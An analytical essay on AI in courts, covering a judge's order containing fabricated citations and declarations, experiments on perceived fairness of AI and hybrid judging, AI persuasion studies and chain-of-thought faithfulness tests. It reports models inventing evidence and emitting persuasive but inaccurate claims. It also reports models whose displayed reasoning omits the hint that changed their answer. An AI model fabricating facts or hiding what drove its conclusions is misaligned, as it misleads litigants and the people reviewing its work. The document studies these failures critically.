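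Wingate answered on October 21 that he would not do so, but that he had changed his chambers' procedures. A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have exposed *Cousins*, because the case doesn't exist, but not the invented declarations or the misquoted law, which a reviewer could find only by checking the case file and the statute. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the federal courts' interim guidance recommends independently verifying everything a model writes. That guidance came out 11 days after the order.

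Grassley thanked both judges for admitting their mistakes. In remarks published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he called the errors "reckless" and said the judges had made matters worse by removing their orders from the public record without explanation. In his view, this refusal to accept responsibility eroded public confidence in the courts.

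### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

In an opinion dated June 30, 2025, Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. On July 22 the company's lawyers told him that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made, quoted words that were not in the cited decisions, and reversed the outcomes of some cases. For example, it described lawsuits that judges had dismissed as ones they had refused to dismiss. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

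Neals told Grassley's committee that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Both his chambers and the intern's law school prohibited this, but he had told his staff about the rule only orally. He has since put it in writing and added several levels of review.

Some judges think a ban is the wrong response. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI herself, told Bloomberg Government that new interns learned to write with these tools and may arrive thinking that using them is fine. She has written guidelines for her chambers instead. A written ban corrects that misunderstanding, but a judge still needs another way to catch an intern who ignores it. Looking up the citations would have exposed the false quotations whether or not a model had produced them, so Neals's new review procedure is probably more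 useful than his ban.

In late August Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025). The unchanged outcome could mean that the result had good support all along, or that a judge who had already published a conclusion looked for better reasons to keep it. Having a new judge start from the briefs would be a better test of whether the result was supported, and the appeals court eventually ordered this in Mississippi.

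### The appeal

The state appealed the injunction to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, as Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports. On October 22, 2026, the panel vacated, or cancelled, the injunction and told the chief judge of Wingate's court to reassign the case to another judge.

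In an opinion that Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", manipulated the governing law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The invented facts are weak evidence for that last charge. Listing the wrong plaintiffs helps nobody, and although an invented declaration might help the plaintiffs, carelessness explains both errors.

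The opinion describes fabrications in the July order and its replacement, but the injunction under appeal dates from August, so the fabrications can't fully explain why it was overturned. The majority also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the Mississippi law, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

The fabrications are more directly relevant to the change of judge, which the Fifth Circuit rarely orders. The court uses two tests. In the first, it asks whether the judge could put his mistaken views out of his mind, and whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice without an unreasonable amount of repeated work. In the second, it asks whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both tests.

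Judge Catharina Haynes wrote a three-sentence concurrence and joined only the opinion's last paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and reassigns it to another judge. She added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate. All three judges agreed that the case should be taken from Wingate, but only two endorsed the harsh language and the ten pages of instructions.

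The panel imposed no sanctions. Robinson contrasts this with the fines and professional discipline that lawyers risk when they file invented citations. The contrast is a little unfair to the panel, because an appeals court's main job is to correct the order, and complaints about a federal judge's conduct go through a separate procedure. Still, a lawyer who had filed Wingate's first order as a brief would probably have been sanctioned.

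The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. Their lawyer told ABC News that the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused the request (*Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*, 2026).

### False content, missing review and concealment

The false content harmed the state because a court stopped it from enforcing a law based partly on evidence that did not exist. The parties had lawyers who knew the case, and they repaired most of the damage within three days. If a prisoner had filed a petition without a lawyer, similar errors might have gone uncorrected.

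The missing review did more damage to the order as an explanation of the ruling. Most people who read a ruling never see the case file, so they rely on the judge to have checked the ruling against it. Wingate's explanation protects his reputation as a lawyer, but it also shows that readers could not rely on that check, because his court blocked a state law with a text that nobody had finished reviewing. Skipping the review would have been just as wrong if the clerk had made the same mistakes without a model. But clerks seldom invent four witnesses, and a model can do so in polished prose, so skipping the review is riskier for courts that use models.

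Concealment did the most harm to trust because it casts doubt even on sound orders. If courts announce every serious correction, the public can take the absence of an announcement as some evidence that an order is sound. People lose that evidence when courts quietly replace faulty orders and keep the old date, and they have to wonder about every order they read.

This harm depends on somebody finding out. If the state had not kept a copy, Mississippians might have trusted the court as much as before, and a survey would have found its perceived legitimacy intact. Its normative legitimacy would still have been lower, because their trust would have rested on checks the court had not made.

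### A warning about appearances

In February 2026, in an appeal from Judge Rodriguez's decision about Texas election law, another Fifth Circuit panel, also including Engelhardt, commented on judges' use of AI. Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal he had used AI as an aid in a Texas election case, but the panel was not certain it was this one. The panel quoted Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added, "nor must the public perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reprints the passage.

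Grassley's half of the sentence is about how judges decide, so a judge can satisfy it only by doing the work herself. She can satisfy the panel's half by keeping quiet, because it is about what people believe. If Rodriguez was describing his comparison of a model's draft with rulings he had already published, the model had no part in his judgment, and he was warned for talking about an experiment.

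The October decision gives judges a reason to disclose using a language model, because Wingate's silence counted against him. But it counted against him only after the fabrications came to light, so silence still looks safer than disclosure for a careful judge, as it did after Padilla's case. The Fifth Circuit could change that by saying what judges should disclose and counting accurate disclosure in their favour.

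## Experiments on whether people find human, AI and mixed judging fair

The Fifth Circuit panel worried about what the public would think if judges outsourced their judgment to AI. Researchers have tested this by telling people that a human, an algorithm or both decided a case and asking how fair that was. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two such experiments with almost 6,800 Americans. They found that people rate the same decision as less fair when a machine made it than when a human did, a difference they call the human-AI fairness gap.

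### A man who always loses

In September 2020, 1,710 people chosen to resemble the US population each read one short story about John Smith, aged 25. In one story, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In another, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her. The decision goes against John in every story, and in the manslaughter story he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years.

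Chen and colleagues randomly varied three details of the stories. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing with an algorithm, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable, meaning that it followed a flowchart anyone could retrace, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Interpretability here is different from giving reasons, which other experiments vary.

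Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the rating by 0.30 points. In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points, with hearings and interpretable decisions each adding about 0.29. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread). Many people who read about the algorithm therefore rated it higher than others rated the human.

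The kind of case affected fairness ratings more than who decided it. The human arbitrator who refused the refund was rated 3.59, while the algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence was rated 4.42. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have thought that the shop owed John his money. The fairness gap was somewhat larger for the sentence (0.56) than for the refund (0.35), but that difference could be due to chance.

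### What a hearing can and cannot offset

In the second experiment, the average effects of a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to 0.58 points, equal to the gap. An algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and argue that courts might be able to afford it because a hearing before a machine may cost less than one before a judge.

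But a hearing before the algorithm offsets the gap only if the human judge does not give one. A hearing improved the human judge's rating at least as much as the algorithm's. The gap was 0.65 points when both gave John a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, though this increase could be due to chance. The finding is useful for disputes that courts now decide on paper, but it gives no reason to think that people would accept a hearing before a machine in place of one before a judge.

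### Accuracy or understanding

People might prefer a human judge because a human can understand them. To check this, Chen and colleagues asked participants in the bail experiment how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been given a good chance to make his arguments.

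They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through a particular belief. Beliefs about accuracy explained 0.174 points of the 0.594-point gap in fairness ratings between the human and the algorithm, or 29%, so people didn't mark the algorithm down only because they thought it made more mistakes. Beliefs about thoroughness explained 27% of the gap, and beliefs about understanding explained 12%. Beliefs about the chance to make arguments explained only 2%, even though a hearing clearly raised the ratings.

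Chen and colleagues consider this encouraging for AI judges, because researchers can measure accuracy and the public can learn the results. But participants rated fairness before answering the other questions, so those who disliked the algorithm may have lowered their accuracy ratings to match their fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis relies on an assumption nobody can verify, because they could not randomly assign people's beliefs.

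By contrast, participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022) rated machines as less fair than humans, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate. Adjusting for their views on accuracy hardly changed the difference. The participants were 1,598 Americans on a website for small paid tasks, who were asked about decisions on where the police should search people, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. None of these was a court decision, so the result doesn't refute the bail experiment, but it suggests that a machine with a proven record might still face some resistance. Such a record would also be hard to prove in disputed questions of law.

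### Adding a human reviewer

Most courts that use models keep a human in charge, so *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid procedure in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm or through the hybrid procedure. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judging, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation.

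A seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes the design of an earlier version, which had more than 4,800 observations. Participants read about a court with no human oversight, a court with no algorithm, or a hybrid. In the human and hybrid courts, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. Even the brief review closed the gap.

In the published experiments, the hybrid closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both results would make sense if human judges are less reassuring to people who have reason to distrust judges. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment on traffic enforcement that fits this explanation. Black participants preferred automatic cameras to a police officer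 after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

### Human-washing

If even a cursory human review satisfies people, a court has little reason to pay for a careful one. Chen and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of human-washing, which means using nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate.

Suppose an algorithm gets ten of every 100 bail decisions wrong. A judge who studies every file corrects seven of those errors, leaving three, while a judge who glances at the recommendation corrects one, leaving nine. If the public considers both procedures equally fair, a court that uses the quicker one saves most of its judges' time and loses no public support. Any court or arbitration service that promotes light review as a way to save money has this incentive to keep review brief.

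*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found, in a prediction task with 292 participants, that human involvement made people more willing to use an algorithm but made the decisions less accurate.

People are not always blind to the quality of review. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the version with thorough review said that an official would analyse every case as well as the algorithm. The version with light review said that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

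| Who decides | Fairness |
|---|---|
| Human with an algorithm, thorough review | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 |
| Human with an algorithm, light review | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 |

Participants clearly preferred thorough review to light review. But they rated light review about as highly as judging done entirely by a human, which is enough for human-washing to succeed.

A participant could reasonably think that a judge who can reject a bad recommendation offers some protection, even if she reads quickly. The stories gave no information about how often she rejected one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also read about only one level of review, as did those in the earlier version of the follow-up. People who read both descriptions, or who learned how many mistakes each kind of review missed, might be harder to satisfy.

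### A computer program as law clerk

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* describes a Kenyan survey that tested a smaller role for machines, doing legal research for a court. Participants came from a national sample balanced by age, gender and region, and each read four stories about someone accused of breaking a rule. In one story, the government has banned riding a bodaboda (a bicycle or motorcycle taxi) in shopping malls to prevent injuries to shoppers, and a man named Martin rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by the research of either "a legal researcher" or a "special computer program".

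Participants rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.51 when a human did the research and 3.49 when the program did. The court's reading of the rule made a much larger difference, with an average of 3.40 when it followed the rule's wording and 3.59 when it followed the rule's purpose. The results were about 25 times as likely if the source of the research had no effect as if it had one. Participants rated the decision less legitimate with the program in only one of the four stories, about a ban on sleeping in a train station, and by 0.12 points.

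The words "special computer program" may have made some participants think of a legal database, which judges have used for decades, rather than a chatbot that writes its own analysis. The task also matters, since *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) found that people consider algorithms fairer for gathering information than for later stages of judging. But in Avery's experiment, a ruling lost some moral authority even when AI had done only the research, so the Kenyan result may not hold elsewhere.

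### Race and judges who use AI

For *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on only her own expertise, only an AI tool, or both. Participants also picked words to describe what they had read. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point, and each negative word, such as "biased", subtracted one.

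| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Every difference between neighbouring columns is statistically significant. The judge who combined AI with expertise did better than the one who relied on AI alone, but closed only 56% to 72% of the gap between AI alone and expertise alone, depending on the measure. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, combining the two closed the whole gap.

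The results support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that Black participants showed greater trust and perceived fairness in AI-augmented decisions than White and Hispanic participants did. Black participants rated judges a little higher on average across all three versions, including the one without AI. When Fine and colleagues combined the bail and sentencing stories, the effect of AI on legitimacy and procedural justice did not differ significantly by race. For procedural justice, the pattern did differ between bail and sentencing, but it is too complicated to show that Black Americans welcome AI in court.

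The higher ratings are themselves surprising because, in a survey that Fine and colleagues cite, 84% of Black adults said that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. The researchers suggest that people who have suffered from judges' biases may hope that AI will reduce them. That hope might explain a preference for AI, but not higher ratings for a judge who doesn't use it.

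### Why the ratings of mixed judging differ

Earlier research was also inconsistent. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of studies from many fields, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. In a more recent experiment, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate a legal decision after telling them that a human, an AI or both had made it. Participants rated the AI judge as significantly less fair than the human judge, and the hybrid as about equally fair to the human.

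Sample size could explain why this last result differs from that of Fine and colleagues, whose participants marked the mixed judge down by about a fifth of a standard deviation on the two rating scales. If Demir and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had 88 people, and an experiment of that size would detect such a small penalty only about a quarter of the time. Their result is therefore compatible with a small penalty for mixed judging. Sample size can't explain the result of Chen and colleagues, who had thousands of participants.

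The type of case doesn't explain the difference either, because both Fine and colleagues and the 2026 follow-up used bail and sentencing. The wording of the stories is a better explanation. Fine and colleagues compared the mixed judge with one who relied fully on her expertise, so using the tool could look like relying less on expertise. In the earlier version of the follow-up, some of the human judges did only a brief review, which is an easier standard for a mixed judge to meet. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's thorough hybrid added an algorithm to a complete human analysis, and their participants liked it better than the human alone. People may care whether the human still does the whole job, and the stories differ on this.

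The questions also differed. Fine and colleagues combined a question about the judge in the story with general statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial". A short story about one judge should have less effect on someone's opinion of judges in general, which may be why the word score fell so much more than the other two measures. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked only about the procedure that John faced.

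What the technology is called may also affect how fair people find its use. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that a 2018 study by the law professor Ric Simmons found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made with and without a "computer program", nearly the same phrase as in the Kenyan survey. However, Chen and colleagues cite Simmons's study as showing that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. An experiment that changed only the label, from "computer program" to "algorithm" to "AI", would measure how much the wording affects perceived fairness.

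### Stories with nothing at stake

Participants in all these experiments read short stories about strangers and lost nothing if the judge was wrong. In the two experiments on John Smith, about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether he had had a hearing, which someone who had just lost his liberty would remember. This inattention probably made the measured effect of a hearing too small. It could also hide a difference between thorough and brief review if the story mentioned the review only in passing.

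Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure used if the decision affected them personally. The answers did not seem to differ from those about using it for the public. But participants only imagined being affected, and it is hard to say which way real stakes would change the results. A defendant facing prison might care more about being heard by a person, or might accept any judge who seemed likely to release him.

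The ratings also don't measure what people would do. Chen and colleagues worry, based on research such as Tyler's, that people who think robot judges are unfair will be less inclined to obey the law. A court could test this in small claims cases. With the parties' consent, it could randomly assign each case to a judge alone or to a judge who reviews a model's recommendation, and tell the parties which they had. It could then record how many losing parties appealed and how many paid without being forced to.

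## Experiments on whether reasons win people over

The robot-court experiments varied whether anyone could retrace a decision, but not whether the person who lost received an explanation. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested explanations directly in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They recruited 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education, and showed each of them three refusals by public authorities. In these cases, an asylum seeker wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to take a master's degree in psychology.

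About half the participants read letters that an official named Meyer had signed. The others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated, with no human involved. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. Anyone who failed an attention check, such as a question about which city the asylum seeker's sister lives in, could not finish the survey.

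### Five versions of one letter

The asylum seeker, M, fled from Afghanistan and lives in a reception centre in Cologne. He asks to move to Hamburg because his sister lives there. The authority refuses, and each participant read one of five versions of its letter:

- M learns only that the authority has rejected his application.
- The letter adds that the rejection is based on the current regulations for moving asylum seekers. (The daycare letter refers to the "applicable regulations".) This reason is empty, because M could have assumed as much.
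- The letter sets out the rule instead. An asylum seeker may move only to reunite with family or for an equally important reason, such as medical treatment, and only a spouse or a minor child counts as family.
- The letter sets out the rule and applies it to M. No such relative of his lives in Hamburg, and the authority sees no other reason of comparable weight.
- The letter sets out the rule and tells M what would have changed the result. If his wife or minor child lived in Hamburg, the authority would have let him move.

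In computer science, a counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have changed the result. Such explanations suit complex machine-learning systems because a programmer can often find a change in the inputs that would reverse the output, even when nobody can say what caused the original output.

The table gives the average ratings across the three refusals. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the last two figures for automated decisions, so the table follows the gaps stated in the main text.)

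| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty reference to regulations | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| The rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
| The rule applied to the person | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Both kinds of individual reason raised the rating of human decisions by about 0.8 points and of automated decisions by 1.1 to 1.2 points, so the gap between them shrank by roughly two-thirds. The difference between the two kinds of reason could be due to chance. Even the best-rated letter scored about 4, the middle of the scale, perhaps as much as an authority can expect when it turns someone down.

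Henning and Langenbach write that individual reasons effectively closed the gap in some cases. That fairly describes the university letters, where the gap fell to 0.06 and 0.08 points. In M's case the gap was still 0.18 and 0.22 points, close to the overall average, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. In the daycare case, a significant gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained.

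An automated decision with an individual reason scored well above a human decision with none (3.87 against 3.22). This supports Volokh's guess that full explanations could make people more willing to accept an AI judge. But a human decision with the same explanation still scored slightly higher.

### Why empty reasons are a warning

The empty reference to regulations raised the rating of human decisions by 0.41 points, half as much as applying the rule to the applicant did. It raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.28 points, about a quarter as much as applying the rule did. In the university case, when Meyer signed the letter, participants rated the empty reason about as highly as the letters telling the graduate that she had 8 credits in biological psychology and needed 10. They rated it higher than the rule alone, which was long and full of references to the admission regulations.

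One explanation is that people trust an official to have applied the regulations but are less willing to trust a machine to have done so. The evidence for this is weak, because the empty reason's effect did not differ significantly between human and automated decisions. However, participants preferred the actual rule to the empty reason when a machine had decided, but not when Meyer had.

An authority can therefore gain some acceptance with a sentence that gives the applicant no information. This creates an incentive similar to the one behind human-washing. But individual reasons gained much more acceptance on average, so an authority that cares about acceptance still has a motive to write them.

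### From letters to judgments

These were administrative decisions with fairly clear criteria. One sentence is enough to tell M that his sister does not count as family under the rule. In the car accident case, however, one sentence stating which state's connections prevailed under South Dakota's standard would not tell Parker why they prevailed. Henning and Langenbach leave open how people would receive reasons for contested, discretionary decisions.

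A court also has to answer arguments from two sides, whereas M had no opponent and made only one argument, that his sister lived in Hamburg. The counterfactual letter mentioned her, while the letter that applied the rule to him did not. The counterfactual letter got the highest rating of the five in his case, though its lead over the letter that applied the rule could be due to chance. An experiment on court rulings could properly test whether answering an argument raises ratings, by varying whether the reasons address the losing side's best point. On Lon Fuller's view of adjudication, answering that point matters more than how much the court writes.

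More importantly for the soundness of decisions, Henning and Langenbach never varied whether the reasons were correct. If the real regulation allowed adult siblings to reunite, the letter applying the rule to M would be wrong, but participants could not have known that and would presumably have rated it just as highly.

Decisions are rated lower when they come without reasons, and the drop is larger when a machine decides. Of the findings, this is the most likely to carry over to courts. German administrative law nevertheless allows authorities to omit the usual reasons from some automated decisions, which saves effort but, judging by these ratings, removes explanations where they would help most.

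### What a label does to the same text

The letters told participants how the authority had reached its decision, but not who had written the explanation. A judge who decides a motion herself and has a model draft the reasons needs to know whether readers care who wrote them. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students, recruited mainly through a Czech university, to assess two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. People had written both documents, and both met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code. Each participant saw one headed "AI-generated document" and the other headed "human-crafted document", and the researchers swapped the headings for about half of the participants.

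Participants rated the documents' correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.69 for documents labeled as human-written and 4.21 for those labeled as AI-written. Thirty-five participants gave the document labeled as human-written a higher score, 7 gave the one labeled as AI-written a higher score, and 33 scored them equally. The label affected students somewhat more than lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

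The label evidently influenced the participants despite their legal training. Harasta and colleagues worry that a judge might reject a valid claim because she knows a model wrote the complaint. A judge who openly uses a model to write her reasons could face a similar penalty, which would give her another motive to keep quiet about it.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Every participant saw both labels, "AI-generated" and "human-crafted", in coloured type and had to score the documents by those names, so many probably guessed what the researchers were studying. They also answered in early 2024, when lawyers had less experience with language models. The results may not apply to rulings, which have to persuade, because the documents were acknowledgements of debt, a form with a few required elements.

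### Professors who did not know the author

Experts may prefer a model's text when it isn't labeled as such. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 American professors of contract law answer the kind of questions students ask after class. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

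The models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 professors preferred the models' answers overall, and only one professor's answers did about as well as the models'. The models won about 73% to 74% of comparisons on questions that ask how the law applies to new facts, almost the same as on questions about what a case held. In a later ranking of more models, with another model as the judge, all of them beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

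This is the closest experiment so far to Volokh's John Henry test, and the models clearly passed it on this task. But the professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing and to do no research, while a judge may spend days on an opinion. The answers were also only about 90 words long. The models might still do worse than a judge who knows the record and is writing a full opinion.

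The professors also chose the answer they preferred, which was not necessarily the correct one. Longer answers won more often, but length and style explained only part of the models' lead. There is some evidence that substance mattered too. The professors could flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning, and they flagged 12.06% of their colleagues' answers and 3.53% of the models'. They all taught from the same casebook, so they were well placed to notice mistakes.

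The professors' preference is compatible with the Czech result because the two experiments tested different things. Harasta and colleagues varied the label on the same text, while Salinas and colleagues compared different texts without labels. A court that discloses its use of a model might gain from better prose and lose from the label, and neither experiment shows which effect is larger. Showing new readers the pairs of texts the professors compared, with true labels, false labels and no labels, would measure both effects.

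### Lay readers and whole opinions

No experiment seems to have given members of the public complete judicial opinions written by models and asked what they thought of them. Avery's experiment used identical rulings, so it measured the effect of a label rather than of a model's writing. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two related experiments, which suggest that jurors may treat an AI's opinion on a par with a human judge's in some contexts. But a juror uses the opinion as advice in reaching a verdict, whereas a losing party has to decide whether to accept a decision against her.

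The best evidence on how a model's own arguments affect ordinary people comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

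Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people respond to reasons, but less so because the facts the models supplied were unreliable.

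### More claims, less accuracy

Instructions that led the models to make more checkable claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim, but the claims became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive also raised the open models' share of inaccurate claims by about two percentage points.

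Suppose one text makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 20, six of them false. If each claim moves readers 0.3 points, whether or not it is true, the second text will move them three points further than the first, although it is much less reliable.

When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to make up information, more of its claims were false but it did not become more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to help. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. For a court, this is less sinister than a model that deceives on purpose, but the reader still gets false statements.

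More recent models are also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and keep their messages as short as the debaters', who had by then also been coached. These limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

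Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

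### How far this applies to a ruling

Someone reading a ruling cannot raise objections and get answers, as they could in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. People may also resist persuasion more when the text concerns their own job or liberty than when it concerns a policy, and a party with a lawyer can have the lawyer check the text.

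However, judicial opinions are full of the specific, checkable claims that persuaded people most in these experiments, and few litigants can check them on their own. The invented evidence in the first Mississippi order consisted of such claims.

Disclosing that a model wrote the text might not protect readers much from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is compatible with the lower ratings that Harasta and colleagues found, since a reader can rate a text lower because of its author and still move closer to its conclusion. A survey that asked only how fair or correct a ruling seemed would miss that change in opinion.

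The effects fade over time. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier experiments, though, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The losing party in a US federal civil case usually has 30 days to appeal, so a convincing but mistaken ruling could discourage her from appealing until the deadline has passed and the ruling is final.

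## Tests of whether a model's displayed reasoning is its real reasoning

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps, and any explanation in the answer itself, are the model's displayed reasoning. Displayed reasoning is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the answer. It can persuade readers, and even be legally correct, without being faithful, so readers may be wrong to assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

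### The hint test

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with an added line, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, calculates the faithfulness rate as

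(changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the hint changes 20 of its answers to C. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%. The other 80 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added text suggesting a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and information supposedly obtained without permission. According to Young, when a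 hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate faithfulness.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without using artificial, planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

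### An irrelevant fact in a court file

In a court file, the hint can be a fact that should not matter. Suppose a court tests a model on 200 past age discrimination cases in which the employer asked for summary judgment. The model reads each file twice, the second time with an added sentence saying that the employee belongs to a small religious sect. Without the sentence, the model sends 120 cases to trial. With it, the model rules for the employer in 16 of those 120, and two of the 16 opinions mention the employee's religion. The faithfulness rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. The other 14 opinions might say that a remark about a "longer runway" is too vague to show bias. An appeals court that read one of them would find an ordinary legal argument and might well affirm.

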